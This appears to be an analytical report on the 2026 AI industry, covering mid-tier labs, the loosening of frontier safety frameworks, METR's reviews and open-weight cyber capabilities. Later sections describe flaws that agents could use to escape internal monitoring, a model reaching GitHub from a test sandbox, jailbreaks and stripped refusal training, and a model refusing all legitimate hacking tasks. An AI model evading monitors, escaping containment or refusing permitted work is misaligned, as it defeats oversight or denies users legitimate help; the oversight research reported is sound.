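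AI21 has done much worse. The Israeli company released a language model the size of GPT-3 in 2021, and investors later valued it at $1.4 billion. *We went through five stages of grief in an hour* (Gilad, 2026), an interview with the two remaining founders in the newspaper Globes, reports that AI21 has since changed its business focus four times, laid off 60% of its staff and lost a founder, Amnon Shashua. At the end of 2025 the Israeli press reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy AI21 for as much as $3 billion. Those talks apparently ended without a deal, because in April 2026 Goldman described the company as still exploring its options. Nvidia supports AI21's latest product.

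### New firms and government customers

New developers have entered the middle as others left it. Thinking Machines Lab, founded in February 2025 by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion five months later, before it had a product. Reflection AI, founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build American open-weight models. Poolside, which trains models for programming, raised $500 million in October 2024.

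These sums reflect investors' hopes rather than customer demand. Thinking Machines' first product was a service for adapting other developers' open-weight models, which is what companies at the small end of the market do. The company also lost two of its co-founders to OpenAI in January 2026, so the leading developers can still hire people away from mid-sized companies without buying the companies.

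Government demand is probably the best reason to expect the middle of the market to last. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). France and Germany planned a binding agreement with Mistral and the software company SAP, according to Germany's digital ministry (BMDS). South Korea is funding its own large national programme. Riehl calls Cohere and Mistral the only leading AI labs based outside the United States and China, so a government that rules out American and Chinese suppliers has few others to choose from.

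In Carroll's theory of resource partitioning, specialists survive because some customers want what the giants don't offer, such as beer from a small brewery. The closest equivalent in AI is governments that care about a supplier's nationality. It is hard to say how many there are. Schwarz Digits cites a McKinsey forecast that "sovereign" needs will account for nearly $600 billion of an AI services market worth more than $1 trillion a year, but Schwarz sells sovereign cloud services and so has an interest in a large number.

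### Who left and who grew

| Firm | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft hired its leaders in March 2024 | Moved to the small end |
| Adept | Amazon hired its leaders in June 2024 | Moved to the small end |
| Character.AI | Google hired its founders in August 2024 | Moved to the small end |
| Aleph Alpha | Turned from general models to services and small models, then agreed to join Cohere | Leaving as an independent firm |
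| AI21 | Changed focus four times and cut 60% of its staff | Shrinking towards the small end |
| Cohere | Recurring revenue rose from $62 million to $240 million in 2025 | Grew |
| Mistral | Valuation rose from about €12 billion to €21 billion in a year | Grew |

Five of the seven have left the middle or are leaving it. But these seven were already well known in 2024, and a list of established firms will always show more exits than entries. If we include the three new American firms, the number of mid-sized developers has fallen from seven to five. If we also include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, there may be as many as before.

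Revenue is a clearer measure. At the end of 2024, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $1 billion, 16 times Cohere's. By the autumn of 2026, it was well over 100 times Cohere's on any plausible estimate. Cohere's revenue grew about sevenfold in that time, but the company still lost most of its relative position. That loss of share meets the third test for a barbell market.

### What the four firms did about safety

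Mid-tier developers helped write some of the industry's first shared norms. In June 2022, Cohere and AI21 joined OpenAI, then a much smaller company, in publishing best practices for deploying language models. They recommended that developers prohibit harmful uses and enforce the ban, evaluate models before release, and document known weaknesses. The document included no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and no outside checks.

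Cohere has since done the most of the four on paper. It has had a head of AI safety, and its research arm has studied harmful prompts in several languages. In February 2025 it published a safety framework, as it had promised at the Seoul AI summit the year before. The framework deals mainly with risks in ordinary business use, such as insecure code and discriminatory output, and gives much less attention to the catastrophic risks that concern the frontier labs. Cohere's 2025 technical report on its Command A model includes tests for content such as violence, self-harm and child sexual abuse. These priorities suit a company that sells to banks, and they match the views of its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, who said in 2023 that debating human extinction was an absurd use of the public's attention.

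Mistral started with fewer safeguards. It released its first model in September 2023 with a notice that it had no moderation mechanisms, and added a moderation service for customers a year later. It made the same promise as Cohere in Seoul but missed the February 2025 deadline. In May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI reported that two of Mistral's image-reading models were 60 times as likely as leading OpenAI and Anthropic models to produce text about child sexual exploitation. The exact ratio may be unreliable because Enkrypt sells safety tools and chose the prompts, but such a large gap is hard to dismiss.

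Aleph Alpha concentrated on helping customers check a model's answers. In 2023 it offered a tool that showed which parts of a text had influenced the output, and in 2024 it released an open-weight model in two versions, one with extra safety training. According to Deutscher, the company builds custom tests for its customers' applications and has published research on reducing false statements. This work is useful to a government office, but it doesn't test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

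AI21's best record is in disclosure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by a Stanford group, scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about matters such as their data, computing power and testing. In May 2024 AI21 and Aleph Alpha each scored 75, while Mistral scored 55, Anthropic 51 and OpenAI 49. By December 2025, under revised criteria, AI21 had 66, still the third-highest of 13, and Mistral had fallen to 18. The index measures openness rather than safety, so a developer with weak safeguards can score well by describing them in full.

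### What is lost when a mid-sized firm leaves

Inflection's departure probably did little harm to safety practice. It had published a frontier safety policy in 2023, but most of its staff moved to Microsoft, which published its own framework in 2025. Losing AI21 and Aleph Alpha would do more harm to disclosure. A regulator that wants a large lab to describe its training data can point to a smaller competitor that already does so, and that argument weakens if the competitor closes.

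A firm that stops training models may still have millions of users. Families have sued Character.AI over harm to teenagers, including a 14-year-old boy who died in February 2024, and in November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats. The boy died six months before the Google deal, so the company's problems began before it gave up training large models. But a company that builds on someone else's model has less control over how that model behaves, and the original developer may never see how people use the product.

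Mid-tier developers have seldom led in addressing catastrophic risks. One exception is Magic, a small coding start-up that published a policy on dangerous capabilities in July 2024, months before Microsoft and Amazon did. Developers behind the frontier have an understandable reason to do less, since their models are unlikely to be the first with a new dangerous ability. That reason weakens if they catch up, which Cohere and Mistral are now raising money to do.

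Their government backers could ask for more on safety. In the September merger announcement, Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty", which concern national control more than dangerous capabilities. Canada's published terms require at least 1,000 new technical jobs and C$1.7 billion of computing infrastructure by 2030 (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). On safety, they require only that Cohere keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Canada will pay in stages and receive regular progress reports, so it could make each payment depend on safety test results.

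## Safety frameworks: how the largest labs set the norm and then loosened it

The frontier labs wrote the AI industry's main safety norm themselves. Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities they would test for and what they would do if they found them. These first frameworks included a promise to stop if safeguards fell short. Other companies copied the format. By mid-2026, all three labs and Meta had weakened that promise.

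### From one policy to twelve

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, describes its original goals in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One was to get developers to prepare protections faster. If a company has announced that training a model with a certain ability would be unsafe without certain protections, its staff will try hard to get them ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. On this view, a promise can be useful even if the company could break it. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and wrote this on the day the company loosened its policy, so his account may give binding promises less weight than people gave them in 2023.

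Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Later that month, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have signed since. The original signatories promised to publish their own frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set in advance.

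METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published policy in December 2025. Eight signatories are missing from that list: IBM, Samsung, Mistral, Inflection, Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu), MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Inflection had published a policy in 2023, before its Microsoft deal. IBM and Samsung are large, but neither competes to build the most capable models, and most of the others are small or mid-sized developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make some of the leading open-weight models, never signed. The norm reached most of the large American developers but few of the companies that release the best open weights.

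### What a framework contains

Most frameworks follow the same steps. The developer describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice produce a biological weapon. It tests its models for that ability before release, and often during training. If a model has the ability or comes close, the developer adds safeguards, such as protecting the weights from theft and limiting what users can do. If the safeguards aren't ready or don't work, the developer halts the release or the training.

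OpenAI's framework, for example, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process without a human. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. It requires them during the development of a Critical model, even one it never plans to release.

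METR checked the twelve policies for nine common elements:

| Element | Policies with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Protection of weights against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | – |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
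| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| A timetable for testing | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Internal or outside accountability | 12 | – |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | – |

Six policies have all nine elements. They belong to the three frontier labs and to Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. Cohere's policy has four, the fewest, and is the only one with no condition for halting either deployment or development. As the norm spread, developers were most likely to omit the parts that were most burdensome to them. Despite their size, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia each left out at least one of the halting conditions.

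The table shows only whether a policy includes an element, however weakly worded. It covers the policies as of December 2025, two months before Anthropic rewrote its own.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, grades developers twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies in six areas, including testing, safety frameworks and whistleblowing, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

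| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

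The three frontier labs average 2.32, and the other six average 0.75, less than a third as much. One sentence in the index lists OpenAI's overall grade as C+, but its tables list a C, which is consistent with how it rounds the other scores down.

A lack of resources can't explain the gap in scores. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025, Meta had 84% of Anthropic's computing power and xAI had about half. Yet Meta's score is half of Anthropic's, and xAI's is a quarter. Alibaba is far larger than Z.ai, but their scores are nearly identical.

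Being at the frontier probably explains a lab's safety practices better than its size does. A lab whose models are the first to gain a dangerous ability has more reason to test for it, and more officials and journalists asking whether it did. Meta's recent record fits this explanation, since it rose from sixth place to fourth after it published a fuller framework and came close to the frontier again. But what the owners want must matter too, because xAI dropped from fourth to seventh despite its computing power, and the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

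The reviewers found that the thresholds in the leaders' frameworks are seldom quantitative, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a model has crossed one. It is also often unclear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement, and Meta's framework gives its board no power over such decisions.

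### How far to trust the grades

The index mostly measures what companies disclose. Its staff worked from public documents and a survey, and had to assume that the companies' statements were true. A developer that does good work in private gets little credit for it. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, and taking part is one of the 37 indicators. They may have ranked highest because careful companies are more willing to answer, or because answering raised their scores.

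The panel is small, and not every reviewer graded every area. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Differences as small as the one between Z.ai and Alibaba are therefore meaningless, but the gap between the top three and the rest is too wide to be the result of a few harsh graders.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry who share the institute's worries about advanced AI. One indicator gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised. This helps explain why no company got higher than a D+ for "existential safety". It affects the ranking less, since the same reviewers judged all nine companies.

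Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, because customers who run the weights themselves can add whatever controls they need. This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as the one for whether a developer stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is far harder once the developer has released the weights. But Mistral also scored badly because it has no published safety framework, and developers of open models can publish one, as Meta and Nvidia both did while they were releasing open weights.

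### The promise to stop

Anthropic's first policy sorted protections into levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

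Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. Most of the stricter standards are in the recommendations. For a model that could automate AI research, for example, they call for security strong enough to stop well-resourced, state-backed thieves from stealing its weights. Anthropic's own plan for that case includes ambitious research on security, fuller records of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour.

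The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if one paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told Time more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

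Two firm promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will hold back its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that would be affordable to copy, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

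Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic expects. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision to its executives at the time.

The bar for "highly capable" is also high. Anthropic's models meet it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate would fit two years' progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

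Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February. In July it specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress were far faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend could continue without accelerating. This definition is defensible, but Anthropic both sets the threshold and decides when it has crossed it, while also having to meet the requirements that crossing it triggers.

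Anthropic has in effect replaced much of its promise to stop with new duties to disclose. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. If its case rests largely on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. The trust can also order an outside review.

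### What the other three did

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already allowed for competitors' conduct in their frameworks a year earlier. In February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that some protections do little for society unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on theirs. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

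Meta got a similar result through how it defined its thresholds. In its 2025 framework, it promised to stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold if it couldn't reduce the risk. But the thresholds depended on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already offers the same help, Meta's adds nothing unique, and the threshold may never apply. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids this problem because that baseline doesn't change as other companies' models become more dangerous.

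The index's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had since effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and that Meta had also backed away from its own. One reviewer said Anthropic had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", though the dates suggest it wasn't the first to loosen its commitments. But Anthropic's retreat may have done the most damage to the norm, because it had invented the format and made the firmest promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

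Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The new clauses are harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which all four companies signed. Those included a promise not to develop or deploy a model with unmanageable risks, and made no exception for competitors' actions.

### Which competitors mattered

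The evidence suggests that competition among the frontier labs, more than pressure from open-weight developers, weakened these promises.

The companies' own words suggest that the pressure to loosen came from other leading labs. OpenAI's clause refers to another frontier developer, and "blazing ahead" describes competitors at the front. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". Open models had not taken much business from the leaders when Anthropic changed its policy, judging by the survey that Tully and colleagues had published a few months earlier.

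The timing of the earlier changes is harder to interpret. Google DeepMind updated its framework two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, probably too soon for R1 to have been the reason. OpenAI changed its framework three months after the release, so it had time to react. R1 showed that a company could come close to the leaders without publishing a safety framework, and someone at OpenAI very likely had it in mind.

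Open-weight developers may matter more as an obstacle to restoring the promises. If the best open models stay about four months behind, a leader will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else will soon match it, so Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead will rarely apply. The same problem affects proposals for a joint pause. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing. The Future of Life Institute notes that each wanted well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Most of those Chinese companies release open weights, and few have published a framework that anyone could check.

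The labs have still shown some restraint under their weaker promises. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company may act carefully without a binding rule. It also shows that much now depends on each company's judgement of its own models.

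### METR's reviews in 2026

If companies explain their decisions instead of following fixed rules, someone outside the company has to check the explanations. METR, which proposed the frameworks, has taken on much of this work.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto the review or remove parts of it, though it removed nothing.

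A second review followed in November, with much better access to Anthropic's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but this time it also found that the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The disagreement matters because many of Anthropic's obligations take effect when a model crosses a threshold.

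In October, METR examined how OpenAI monitors the AI agents its own staff use. The researchers found several weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to escape monitoring, and the system did not cover some of the agents' activity, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

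Both companies gave METR access voluntarily, and Anthropic has since expanded that access. Akinai (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access* that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and that Anthropic has no veto over the analysis they publish. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the idea to regulators placing supervisors inside banks.

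*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors. A bank can't send its supervisors away, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR also has a small staff, and it discloses that some of them have close friends at AI companies. People move between the two organizations too. Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they don't show that its findings are lenient. The November review publicly questioned Anthropic's judgement on one of the most important thresholds in the company's policy.

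A more basic problem, according to Cotra, is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so a reviewer often has no clear standard to apply. Even an independent auditor with full access would face this problem.

### Models for internal use only

A company's staff may use a model to write code, run experiments and help train its successor before the public knows the model exists. A flaw at that stage could affect later models, or the evidence about whether they are safe. Customers, journalists and academic testers can't use the model, so they can't look for problems.

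The most capable model covered in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was one that the company had not released and identified only as "Model 2". Anthropic rated it slightly more capable overall than its Mythos 5.

Anthropic's policy covers some internal models. A Risk Report must include any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and any others that it considers significantly riskier than those it has already covered. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model is significantly riskier. Staff could therefore be using it for some time before outsiders learn of it.

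Other companies disclose less. Of the nine in the index, only OpenAI described how its outside testing relates to internal use, and it admitted that outside testers finished only after "some period of broad internal use". In the first safety frameworks, developers promised what they would do before releasing a model, but they can now use a model internally for months before releasing it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether AI agents inside a company could escape its control, is the widest outside look at internal models so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily. No mid-tier developers or Chinese companies closest behind the leaders took part.

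## Kimi K3 and the safety of open-weight releases

In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Its developer, Moonshot AI, is one of the Chinese companies closest behind the leaders. The testers found that K3 was much worse at hacking than the best American models, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Moonshot released the weights on schedule four days later. By October, newer open-weight models were far better at hacking than K3, and nobody can withdraw these models once people have downloaded them.

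### Eleven days in July

Moonshot opened K3 to users of its website and apps on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Moonshot's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Like Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, K3 is a mixture of experts, and it activates 16 of its 896 experts, or fewer than 2%, for each token. Moonshot reports that changes to design and training made K3 use computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. Moonshot also says K3 still trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

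On 23 July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the two governments' model-testing bodies, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The first of the assessment's two tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks in June. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

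The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had already done this, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

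K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task. The testers had to turn off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capability, but those safeguards are on in the public versions. K3 was less capable at hacking than the American models, but its users could access a larger share of its capability.

### What the test left out

The Last Ones is easier than a real break-in because it has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through it that its designers built in. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

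Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. One success in ten is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere between 0.3% and 45%. The estimate of K3's overall cyber ability also has a wide margin of error, because it comes from ExploitBench alone. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, and those tests covered only hacking, so the results don't show whether K3 would help someone make a biological weapon.

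K3 may also be more capable than its tests showed. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a study of other open-weight models from the same month, UK AISI made no special effort to get the models' best performance and thought its results were probably slight underestimates. After a release, anyone can train the model further or build better tools around it, so a test of the original version is closer to a minimum than a maximum of what the model can do.

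### What happened after the release

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July as a 1.56-terabyte download, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). In August, K3 reached the internet during a private security test. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over the model's guardrails and how the testers had set up its environment.

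The two institutes updated their assessment on 12 August and still put K3 well behind the frontier. Two days later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3 can build working attacks from start to finish on its own. In October, researchers at Epoch AI used it to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This cost roughly $1,000 for each of six releases, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. K3's failure to complete any attack on ExploitBench had been reassuring in July, but it was no longer a good guide to what open-weight models could do.

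Moonshot's next model improved almost as dramatically. The company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and promised the weights by 4 November. It said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the release wouldn't push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, which asks models to exploit real software flaws:

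| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points. The cuts removed 9.5 points, about a sixth of the improvement. DeepSeek's open model did better than the model with the cuts, so anyone who wanted the missing ability could get about half of it elsewhere. This is the collective action problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for loosening its own policy.

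Moonshot deserves credit for measuring the loss and publishing it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the account frank and unusual for a product launch, but points out that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights were available.

### How many months behind

Evaluators usually measure the cyber lag by finding the older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one. UK AISI did this in July with 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and with simulated networks such as The Last Ones. Epoch AI did it in October with a version of its capabilities index restricted to cyber tests (Lee and Barry 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

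| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 6–7 months |

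UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so by its figures open models were catching up. Epoch's longer estimate seems to suggest that open models then fell further behind, but the two organisations appear to count differently. UK AISI counts the months between the two models' releases, while Epoch counts back from October, even though Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. If we count from that announcement, Epoch's scores give a lag of about four to five months, which is within UK AISI's range.

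Both estimates depend on limited evidence. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the index scores come from only a few tests. UK AISI gives less weight to its simulated networks because it has fewer of them. Open models did worse on the long attacks on these networks than on short tasks, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that they sometimes generalise less well than their scores imply. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. UK AISI is more cautious about the cause, since a model that stalls halfway through a network may lack hacking skill or may be bad at carrying out a long plan.

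Open-weight models may lag closed models by a little more in cyber capabilities than in general capabilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier in early December.

During the lag, the strongest hacking models are available only with safeguards, which gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools without those safeguards. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April is the clearest example. Fasano and colleagues report that selected partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. They consider GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview in its ability to build attacks, which would mean that the head start lasted about four months. Epoch's index scores GLM-5.3 at 160 and Mythos Preview at 165, so the head start may have been somewhat longer.

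Attackers also care about price. At list prices, one run on UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but a user could make more than 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### Why nobody can recall the weights

Every request to a closed model passes through a hosted service, so the developer can screen it with a separate filter, check the answer before sending it, keep records and ban the user. If people find a way around the safeguards, the developer can fix those safeguards for everyone at once. It can also withdraw the model.

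The filters, records and bans are part of the hosted service, so the developer can't use them once someone runs a downloaded model on their own machines. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but UK AISI notes that users who have the weights can often remove this tendency easily. A developer that discovers a problem can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch to it or stop people from sharing copies of the old one. Moonshot could shut down its own K3 service without affecting downloaded copies. Honest users also value this permanence, because it protects their products from a supplier's later changes.

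Testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones because developers can't take back weights they have released. If testers miss a dangerous ability in a closed model, the developer can still act on what users discover later. Before K3's release, the only public evidence from government testers came from two cyber tests, which the testers called preliminary.

### Models that don't refuse

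SaferAI, a non-profit, compared the safeguards of open and closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in cyber and biology capabilities. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, which is research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark.

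CAISI (2026) had judged the same model less harshly in July. It called GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed because they allowed help with developing attacks but blocked some other requests. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since the testers may have used quite different tasks.

A high refusal rate isn't always good, because many dual-use tasks are legitimate work. A model that refuses every hacking task is little use to someone testing a hospital's defences. SaferAI's result shows that GLM-5.2 doesn't distinguish legitimate users from attackers, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.7 distinguishes them well.

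Closed models have weaknesses too. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Safeguards also differ between developers. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on Claude, though Anthropic was comparing its own model with a competitor's. Attackers may improve on techniques that fail today, but the developer of a closed model can respond when they do.

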